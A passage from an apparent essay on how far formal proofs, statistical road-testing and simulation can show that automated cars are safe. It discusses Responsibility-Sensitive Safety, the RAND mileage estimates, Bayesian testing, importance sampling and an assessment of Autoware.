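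Such a proof can cover an enormous number of images and still leave out most of what matters on a street. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values. If each value can rise or fall by one brightness level or stay the same, the proof covers more than 10^3,800 images. But the pedestrian is standing in the same place in practically all of them, so the engineer needs another proof if she takes a step to the left.

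One set of competition problems does move the camera, but only by tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 48 kilometres an hour travels that far in less than a millionth of a second.

Another set uses a second neural network to generate pictures of the street. Kaulen and colleagues describe a generator whose inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier can then check whether the distance estimated from the picture is always close to the distance that went in. This is progress, because it gives "a vehicle at 20 metres" a mathematical definition. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and showing that those include what a camera will record in traffic would take separate evidence.

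### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Proof has achieved more in planning, where an engineer can take the positions and speeds of other road users as given. The best-known result is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the model, which is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision, provided that other people behave within reasonable limits. The paper rules out a guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot stop another car from swerving into it.

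The simplest case is a single lane with one car behind another. The rear car must leave enough room to stop if the front car suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case the rear car is speeding up when this happens, takes a moment to respond and then brakes relatively gently. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car at no more than b_max. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 metres a second (about 48 kilometres an hour), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s².

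| Part of the formula | Metres |
|---|---|
| Distance the rear car covers at its original speed while responding | 6.7 |
| Extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.25 |
| Distance it needs to brake from 14.4 m/s to a stop | 25.92 |
| Less the distance the front car covers while stopping | −11.2225 |
| Safe distance | 21.6475 |

The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 21.6 metres, nearly five car lengths.

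The formula covers one emergency stop, and an inductive argument extends it to a whole journey. The rear car starts with a safe gap. The cars cannot collide while the gap stays safe, because it must fall below the safe distance before it reaches zero. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must begin the proper response defined in RSS. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a, and then it must brake at b_min or harder. The formula allows for this behaviour, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops in time. If it has stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. In both cases the car continues from a safe gap, so the same argument applies again.

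When several vehicles are nearby, the car can work out its proper response to each one separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Five neighbours require five short calculations, and the car doesn't have to consider every combination of what they might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules with this in mind. If the rules had also required a front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

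*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems, to confirm the part of RSS that covers one car following another. People can guide such a program through a proof, so it doesn't need an algorithm that works for every system.

### What the guarantee rests on

The proof is sound, and it avoids checking every case by making assumptions about what can happen. One assumption is that the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10, as many cars can on dry tarmac, the safe distance rises from 21.6 to 23.9 metres. A rear car that had kept exactly 21.6 metres and then responded in the gentlest way the rules allow would hit the front car at about 15 kilometres an hour. If the front car hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost at once, the rear car would need nearly 33 metres.

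An engineer could assume that the front car brakes harder, but the car behind would then have to keep a longer distance. With no upper limit on the assumed braking, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally that way. They want regulators to set the assumed values. Regulation would settle how much braking a car must allow for, but it would not change how hard other vehicles can brake.

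RSS also needs correct information from the sensors. If the software places the front car two metres further away than it is, the rear car follows two metres too closely, and if the software misses the front car altogether, nothing triggers the proper response. Mobileye therefore proposes detecting every object with at least two independent sensing subsystems. If each fails dangerously in one hour out of 30,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. This is why the company expected about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to be enough to validate the sensors, whereas checking the combined failure rate directly would take around a billion. The argument is statistical, though, and depends heavily on the failures being independent, which they are not if both subsystems overlook a person because of an unusual costume.

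If another road user breaks the rules, RSS requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. The car plans its escape on the assumption that the other driver will keep accelerating, braking or turning as before. The driver may do something else, so the result is weaker than the guarantee for traffic in which everybody complies. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to help human drivers, likewise offers its mathematical guarantees for the case where all road users comply.

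City junctions complicate proofs of safe driving. "Behind" and "beside" have clear meanings on a straight road, but they are less clear where two routes cross, and the proper response to one car can contradict the proper response to another. A car on the main road might also mistake a vehicle approaching a stop sign from the side for one drifting rapidly into its lane, and brake unnecessarily. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model handles junctions with extra definitions based on right of way. Pedestrians and parked vans require more assumptions, such as how fast somebody might run out from behind a van. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later extensions for swerving and for uncertain perception.

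*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes motion in equations but does not state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive what they imply. The paper adds a logic of obligation and permission. The criticism is fair, but further formal work can answer it. The assumptions about braking and perception are harder to deal with because they depend on facts about the street.

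A more basic objection is that a passenger hurt in a crash is no better off because somebody else was to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) sides with Mobileye, on the grounds that avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car is neither possible nor meaningful. That seems right about what a proof can cover, but a car could satisfy RSS perfectly and still be in more crashes than a good human driver, who often allows for other people's mistakes well before they become dangerous.

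### Checking each manoeuvre on the road

A car can also carry out proofs as it drives. Each proof has to cover only the car's current situation, so nobody needs to list every possible situation in advance. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020), whose work Mehdipour and colleagues survey, applied such a system to critical situations recorded in real city traffic.

Before each manoeuvre, the system calculates all the places that other road users could reach while obeying traffic law. It checks that the planned path avoids those places, and that the car could switch from it to a fallback manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe, usually at a standstill. If both checks succeed, the car goes ahead. If either fails or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback it checked earlier. As in RSS, the car must have a safe fallback at the start and end of each step.

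This approach suits learned software because the planner can be an unverified neural network, as long as a simpler program checks what it proposes. At the junction, the checker would let the car begin its right turn only if it could still stop before entering any area the cyclist might lawfully reach. The check covers only lawful behaviour, so a cyclist who jumps a red light may be outside the calculated region. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* describes RSS and similar methods as guaranteeing that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two. The checker also relies on the car's perception, so it cannot protect a cyclist the sensors have missed.

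### Verifying a stand-in for the whole system

One way to include perception is to study the entire driving system in simulation, without examining its internal workings. A tool called QuantiVA does this for one type of scenario at a time, such as emergency braking behind another vehicle. It simulates a large sample of cases with different speeds, distances and weather, and records how close the car comes to a collision in each. It then trains a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict that distance, and estimates how far off the predictions can be. The surrogate has only 100 hidden units, so a verifier can check it completely. If the predicted distance minus the margin of error is always at least 20 centimetres, the tool declares the scenario safe.

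The conclusion is that, with 99.9% confidence, the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of the cases in the chosen ranges. In tests on a research system called Interfuser, QuantiVA could establish only a weaker form of this guarantee, based on the samples alone, for a scenario where a pedestrian walks ahead of the car. A separate two-week search found six violations in 3,150 simulations. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows failures in up to 1% of cases. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met this situation a thousand times a day could have ten failures a day.

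The proof took little time compared with simulating the samples, which averaged 390 hours per scenario. The guarantee applies to cases drawn evenly from the chosen ranges in a simulator, but real traffic may have a very different mix. Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a nonexistent red light, and this counted as safe because it kept its distance from everyone. The developers noticed the fault because the surrogate's predictions were unusually poor in those scenarios.

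### What cheaper proofs would change

Sifakis argued in 2018 that developers cannot guarantee the essential properties of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars at the design stage. The established methods for safety-critical software are expensive, and he thought they were workable only for systems of up to some hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They also depend on the product staying the same. Aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for 50 years of production so that they don't have to change the certified design, while some car makers release new software every month. He proposed proving the parts that are small enough and having the system monitor itself and adapt in use.

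Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, adds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that critical systems need, around one failure in 100 million hours. But a learned planner with a verified checker around it may be safer than the planner by itself. His case is strongest for perception, where the checker depends on the same sensors as the perception system it checks.

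Formal proof has come to require much less human labour since he made the first argument, especially in 2026, when AI systems took over a large part of the work. The verification competition provides a small example. Two people at Stony Brook University built a tool called Vibecheck in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent. According to Ladner and colleagues, it came second, while an older tool from the same university came eleventh.

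For driving, this could make it practical to extend the machine-checked part of RSS from a single lane to junctions, or to repeat a proof after every software update. Verification tools could also produce proofs for a separate program to check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. That would help because the tools have bugs, and several gave wrong answers in 2025.

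Cheaper labour neither removes the mathematical limits on what an algorithm can decide nor supplies a model of the street. A proof checker can confirm that a gap of 21.6 metres is enough if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Somebody still has to measure how often drivers on a particular road brake harder than that, or how often the software fails to detect them.

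## How many miles would show that a car is safe

Researchers can count the deaths that automated cars cause in ordinary traffic without a list of scenarios or a model of the street, but the cars have to drive a great many miles. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used that rate to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe.

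### Driving without a death

If a car has the same chance F of killing someone in every mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a death, so such a record is almost no evidence of safety. Over 275 million miles, their chance falls to 5%. If a fleet has driven that far without a death, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

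To find the distance for any level of confidence C, set 1 − Rⁿ equal to C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, the numerator is about −3 and the denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 275 million miles. For events this rare, the distance at 95% confidence is about 3/F, the same rule as for unseen types of scenario.

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance rises to 423 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level car makers sometimes use for components.

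The 95% is the chance that cars as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test, not the probability that a particular fleet is safe. That probability also depends on how likely it seemed, before the test, that the fleet was safe.

### When somebody dies

A large fleet will probably be involved in a fatal crash sooner or later, even if its cars are very safe. The calculation can allow for this. Let m be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause, on average, over the test distance. The chance that they would cause k deaths or fewer is

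e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!)

The developer needs a distance at which this chance is 5%. That requires m to be 3.0 with no deaths (the earlier result), 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. The table converts these values into miles, treating each death as a separate crash.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Deaths per 100 million miles in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
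| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 3 | 711 million | 0.42 |

A fleet with three deaths would therefore need a recorded death rate less than half the human average to show that it was no worse than average.

The developer also has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles, extends the test to 435 million after a death, and extends it again after a second and a third. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would then have about an 11% chance of passing at some point, rather than 5%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn against such extensions in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, because each one gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

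### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

The first calculation shows only that a death rate is below some limit. To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to observe some deaths. If x people die during a test, chance makes that number uncertain by about 1.96√x in either direction, at 95% confidence. As a share of x this is 1.96/√x, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would travel 8.8 billion miles before that many people died, which would take the 100-car fleet 400 years.

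Suppose instead that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and the developer wants to show it. Kalra and Paddock designed a test that cars no better than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing, and cars 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing (the test's power). This test would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the safer cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124, a gap just large enough to stand out from chance. At 5 billion miles, the safer cars would have only a 50% chance of passing. If they were just 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

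Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to study.

| Purpose of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
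| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The imaginary fleet could complete the shortest of these tests in a month. But a good injury record does not prove a good record on deaths. An automated car might avoid most of the minor collisions that people cause and still make a rare kind of error at full speed.

The human rates are uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, which would put the true rates at 382 crashes and 103 injuries per 100 million miles. Deaths are better recorded, but the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test lasting decades would end up comparing the car with an out-of-date rate. The national death rate also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate.

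### An older argument about aircraft

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to sell a self-driving car. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testing ten copies at once until one failed would take about 114,000 years on average, and they thought few projects could afford to test more than ten.

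Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, which uses a statistical model to project how failures become rarer as programmers find and repair faults. They fitted such a model to data from six experimental programs. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Across the six programs, the predicted time for the last fault to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

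*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it removes less risk. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

They also worked out what someone with no prior opinion of a system should conclude from a clean record. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time t is

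t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. The same formula works for distance. After 10 million miles without a death, a fleet has a 91% chance of driving another million without one, but only a 3.5% chance of driving another 275 million. A clean record is therefore much better evidence for a modest expansion than for a very large one.

A car has an easier safety target than an aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, human drivers kill about one person every 3.7 million hours, and a car maker can test hundreds of cars at once. The same reasoning still applies, and Strigini (2021) described the RAND result as "not news". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and that, contrary to a common reading, their earlier paper had not set a fixed limit. They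 added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that engineers then have to ask whether the simulation and its pass marks are right.

### What engineers believe before the test

Before a car goes on the road, its developer has run simulations, checked the design and perhaps proved some properties of the software. With Bayesian statistics, engineers can use this evidence to estimate the probability that the car is safe, then update that estimate as the car accumulates miles.

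Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to the RAND problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and state how confident they are that they have achieved it. They don't have to estimate how dangerous the car is if they have missed the goal. For that case, the method conservatively assumes that the car is very slightly worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one.

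If engineers start out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, their odds are 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, they need odds of 19 to 1, which is 2.1 times higher. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a safe car is more likely than a less safe one to complete it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million such miles. Engineers who start out only 10% confident have odds of 1 to 9, which must rise 171-fold, and that takes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds takes 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure.

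Prior confidence can therefore reduce the required driving by about 200 million miles, but the engineers have to justify that confidence. One way is to use the track record of their methods. Under a formula in the 1993 paper, a team with no initial opinion of its methods would need eight earlier designs that all met the goal to be 90% confident in the ninth. No developer has eight earlier cars known to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the confidence with a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify separately from the learned software. That seems more promising, but the system would still have to detect the danger, which the proofs described earlier could not guarantee.

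A death also adds more to the required mileage when the engineers start out confident that the car is safe than when they start out neutral. The method assumes that a car meeting the goal might be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car has missed it. If the engineers start out 90% confident, a single death raises the requirement under Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the simple RAND calculation, it raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million.

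### New software and new streets

All these calculations assume that the cars stay the same throughout the test, but developers change their software often. If the 100-car fleet received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Driving 275 million miles on one version in a month would take about 15,000 cars running day and night.

Most updates probably make the cars safer, and it would be wasteful to discard all the earlier evidence each time. But nobody can put an upper limit on the harm a bad repair might do, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. If an update made the cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have an even chance of driving the next 6.4 million miles without killing anyone. The 100-car fleet would take three and a half months to drive that far, and would receive three more updates in that time. If nobody died,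 those miles would be added to the long clean record from earlier versions and would look like further evidence of safety.

How much of the evidence from the old version still applies depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. Starting from the 90% confidence described above, Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death.

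| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the engineers' strong initial belief was about the old version, and they claim only that the new one is probably no worse. The table also applies to a car that moves to another city. The confidence is then in the new streets being no more dangerous for it.

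Even when the fleet stays in one place, its test miles may be easier than ordinary ones. Suppose that half of all deaths happen in conditions that make up 5% of driving, such as storms or icy nights, and that the test fleet does not drive in them. In the remaining conditions, human drivers would cause only 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet would have to drive 522 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are. A developer who compared the fleet with the national rate would stop at 275 million.

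The miles may not be independent either. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they may make the same mistake on the same day. If a dangerous fault typically killed three people before the developer withdrew the software, deaths would come in groups of three. For the same overall death rate, these groups would occur a third as often as single deaths, so the distance the fleet would need to drive without a death would rise from 275 million to 824 million miles.

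Zhao and colleagues accept that a constant, independent risk is only an approximation. They suggest that a separate safety system could keep the overall risk fairly steady while the learned software changes, but this would need its own evidence. In a December 2025 email, Strigini agreed that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation anyway (Strigini, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). If a record is too short to support a claim even when nothing changes, it cannot do so in messier conditions.

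### The approval trap

Cars with a human driver have never had to pass a test like this. Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million kilometres, about 22 million miles, before releasing the 2009 E-Class. That is about a twelfth of RAND's shortest distance for deaths. It was enough because the company only had to show that an ordinary driver could control the car, including when an assistance system made a mistake, and not that the car could drive safely by itself.

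Without a driver, the developer loses that argument and has to prove that the car is safe on its own. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called this problem the approval trap. A developer may have built a car that is safe enough to release, but proving this statistically would take so many miles that the developer would have to release the car first to drive them.

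A strict test also rejects many good cars, which makes the trap worse. *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, 2015) uses a Poisson distribution, in which the expected number of events is the test distance divided by the average distance between events. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having no deaths is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time.

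The size of the fleet partly determines whether the trap is real. On the mailing list where Strigini was writing, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones asked why Kalra and Paddock had chosen only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and he called the 400-year figure "just silly". On the same assumptions, that fleet would complete the 275-million-mile test in a little over five months.

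Strigini replied that Jones was answering a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked how to decide whether to allow a car into mass use, and that decision comes before there are 100,000 of them on the road. Judging a large fleet that has been running for years is easier. Strigini compared the decision to approving a new airliner. Most large airliner types have had few accidents, but the US aviation regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

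Jones is right that the 400 years result from the fleet size, and the number of miles is the better figure to remember. Strigini is right that somebody has to approve the large fleet before it can produce the evidence. But regulators can let a fleet grow from 100 cars towards 100,000 in steps, and a clean record at each step gives some support for the next. This limits the number of people exposed to an unproven car, though it does not remove the risk to them. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured early adoption because automated cars would then make roads much safer sooner. Strigini notes that this raises an ethical question about shifting risk between present and future road users.

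### Proposals for needing fewer miles

One way to shorten the test is to count common events and compare the cars with people who drive in the same place. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used records of ride-hail drivers who covered 5.6 million miles in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. They crashed about once every 15,400 miles. If they were mainly responsible for half of these crashes, they caused one about every 30,800 miles. To pass, a driverless fleet on the same streets would have to drive three times that distance, about 92,000 miles, without causing a crash. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the distance is about 510,000 miles.

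A small fleet can drive that far in weeks or months. The method assumes a constant crash rate, and it relies on someone judging fairly who caused each crash, often from a short report. Jäger and colleagues could not calculate a distance for deaths because they had no count of fatal crashes by the human drivers. Their method makes it much easier to show that a fleet causes few crashes, but it does not help with rare and severe ones.

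Betschinske and colleagues reviewed other proposals, using automatic emergency braking as their example, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The table lists the main ones, except those that use simulation.

| Proposal | How it saves miles | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count the car's dangerous errors instead of the harm they cause | Errors are more common than injuries or deaths | Engineers know how often each kind of error leads to harm |
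| Measure how often a hazard arises and how often the car then fails | Engineers can reuse recordings from earlier cars for one of the two | The old recordings resemble what the new car will meet |
| Test redundant parts separately | Each part can have a much higher failure rate than the whole | The parts do not fail together |
| Check the results continuously (sequential testing) | The team can carry on after a failure without starting again | The team sets its pass marks at least as strictly as the requirement |
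| Start from prior knowledge (Bayesian statistics) | Earlier evidence counts towards the result | That evidence still applies to the new car |
| Drive on unusually difficult routes | Failures show up sooner | Engineers can work out how much harder the routes are than normal driving |

Sequential testing mainly helps fleets that have had failures. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it can shorten the minimum distance for a clean record only if the test is very likely to reject good systems (more than 92% likely when unsafe ones have a 1% chance of passing). As for difficult routes, they found nobody who had worked out how many miles the method would save.

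They were also cautious about Bayesian statistics, because there is no accepted way to turn experience with earlier cars into a starting belief. Even how engineers represent complete ignorance changes the distance required. If they give equal weight to every possible death rate, they need 275 million miles, as in the RAND calculation. The Jeffreys prior, a widely used alternative, gives more weight to very low rates and reduces the distance to 176 million miles, with no extra evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend equal weights until there is an agreed method.

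Counting errors instead of deaths could reduce the required test miles the most. Suppose engineers believe that one in every thousand failures to notice a pedestrian ends in a death. They could then allow a thousand times as many of these failures as deaths, and 275,000 miles without such a failure would be enough to show that deaths of this kind are within the limit. But if the true figure is one in a hundred, a car could pass the test while killing ten times as many people as the limit allows. The figure can also change with the software, since more errors will be fatal if the car drives faster or brakes later.

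## What simulation and test tracks can show

A simulator lets a developer crash a car thousands of times without hurting anyone, and it can run many cars at once, which makes the 275 million miles in the previous section seem more manageable. But if simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, crashes are as rare in simulation as on the road. Drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles. As with deaths, estimating such a rate to within 20% takes about 100 events. At Michigan's rate, that requires about 33 million simulated miles, nearly all of them without a crash.

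### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It takes many variables to describe a street, and dangerous events are so rare among their possible combinations that most driving data contain very little information about them.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), a longer preprint, explains why many variables make rarity harder to deal with. Engineers have long had ways to estimate the chance of a rare failure in simpler systems, such as a spacecraft's computer, but these methods can become very inefficient as the number of variables grows. Deep learning copes well with many variables but needs plenty of examples, and rare events provide few.

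Liu and Feng think that talk of a "long tail" misses the main difficulty, because dangerous events would be hard to study whatever the shape of their distribution. Koopman's two imaginary worlds support this view. The world with only 100 kinds of surprise has no heavy tail, but a random simulator would still have to drive an average of 100 million miles to encounter any particular kind.

The rarity of dangerous events also makes it harder to train a neural network to drive. If only one training sample in a million contains useful information, the variance of each learning step can be a million times what it would be with the useful samples alone. As a car gets safer, it produces even fewer useful samples.

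### Making dangerous events common

Testers can make dangerous events happen more often and then correct the results for the increase, a method called importance sampling. Suppose that in a simulator's traffic model, a cyclist at the junction swerves into the turning car's path once in 10,000 passages. The car hits the cyclist in one of every 20 such cases and never otherwise, so the crash rate is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 5 per million passages. A million random passages would produce five crashes on average, but could easily produce two or eight.

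Now suppose the tester makes the cyclist swerve in half of all passages. The tester then weights each passage by its probability in the traffic model divided by its probability in the test.

| | Cyclist swerves | Cyclist does not swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the traffic model | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |

A run of 10,000 passages produces about 5,000 swerves and 250 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again 5 per million. Random simulation would need about 51 million passages to measure the rate as precisely.

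To see why this works in general, let P(x) be the probability of a scenario x in the traffic model and q(x) its probability in the test. Let C(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it does not. The crash rate is

Σ P(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is the average weighted result when the scenarios come from the test. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average equals the model's crash rate. This holds for any q that gives some chance to every scenario in which the car could crash.

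An unbiased method can still give a misleading result in a single test. Suppose the car also hits one cyclist in every 100,000 passages without a swerve, which raises the true rate in the model to 15 per million. There is a 95% chance that no such crash occurs in the 5,000 test passages without a swerve, in which case the tester reports about 5 per million. In most of the remaining cases, one such crash occurs, with a weight of almost 2, and the tester reports about 205 per million. These results average out to 15 per million, but a tester who runs the test once will probably report about a third of the true rate.

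Hazards missing from the traffic model cause a worse error, because more simulation cannot correct it. Suppose that on the real street, a wrong-way cyclist comes out from behind a parked van once in every 25,000 passages, and the car hits half of these cyclists. That adds 20 crashes per million passages, raising the real rate from 5 to 25. If the model has no wrong-way cyclists, the estimate stays at 5, and running more passages only narrows the margin of error around that wrong number.

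### Changing one vehicle at a time

A street has many road users, and each change to what they do multiplies a run's weight by another factor. The junction in the earlier count had 50 choices with four options each. Suppose that at every choice, a tester raises the probability of one option from a quarter to a half and splits the rest equally among the other three. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 1.25 per choice, to 1.25^50, or about 70,000. As a rule of thumb, 70,000 of these runs would give about as much information as one unweighted run.

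Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a few well-placed changes are enough. Most of the traffic behaves naturally, and a background vehicle does something dangerous only at selected moments. Altering two of the 50 choices instead of all of them would give an average squared weight of about 1.6.

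*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator chooses which nearby vehicle to make more dangerous. The simulator multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. If a van has a 1-in-1,000 chance of pulling out, and pulling out would cause a crash half the time, the manoeuvre scores 0.0005. The simulator then adds up each vehicle's scores and makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous.

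The tested car's reactions are not known in advance, so the simulator estimates the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. This works for situations that are hard for people. If the automated car has a weakness that people do not share, the simulator will not target situations that expose it, and the tester may miss it in the same way as the crashes without a swerve.

In 2023 the group published a more powerful version in *Nature*, in which background vehicles learn when to attack. Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that the neural networks controlling them train only on safety-critical data, which addresses the problem of useless samples. The researchers tested the method on a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, adding simulated traffic to the physical road. The method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, which would reduce 33 million miles to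 between 330 and 33,000. It shortens the time needed to measure the crash rate in the simulator but doesn't show whether the rate is the same on real streets.

### A driving test for Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the Michigan group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of a complete, widely used open-source driving system. They treated it as a black box, as an outside examiner would have to treat a company's product. The assessment was limited to daytime driving in a US city, in dry weather, at up to 30 miles an hour.

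The first part resembles a human driving test and covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in. To design the cut-in cases, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and noted the gap and speed difference in each. They sorted possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers had done. They left out trivial cases and those needing harder braking than any driver in the recordings had managed. The 14 competencies included 783 cases in total, each run three times, and a single collision meant failure.

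Autoware failed eight of the 14 tests. It passed the other six: responding to a vehicle that cuts in, following another vehicle, responding to a vehicle that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing, passing a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights.

| Competency Autoware failed | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 99 | 79% |
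| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 297 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 216 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% |

The competencies include at least one example of each main type of collision between vehicles, and of crashes with pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure doesn't measure coverage in the stricter sense used earlier, because one kind of right turn can count as the example of an "angle crash" even though most angle crashes happen in other ways.

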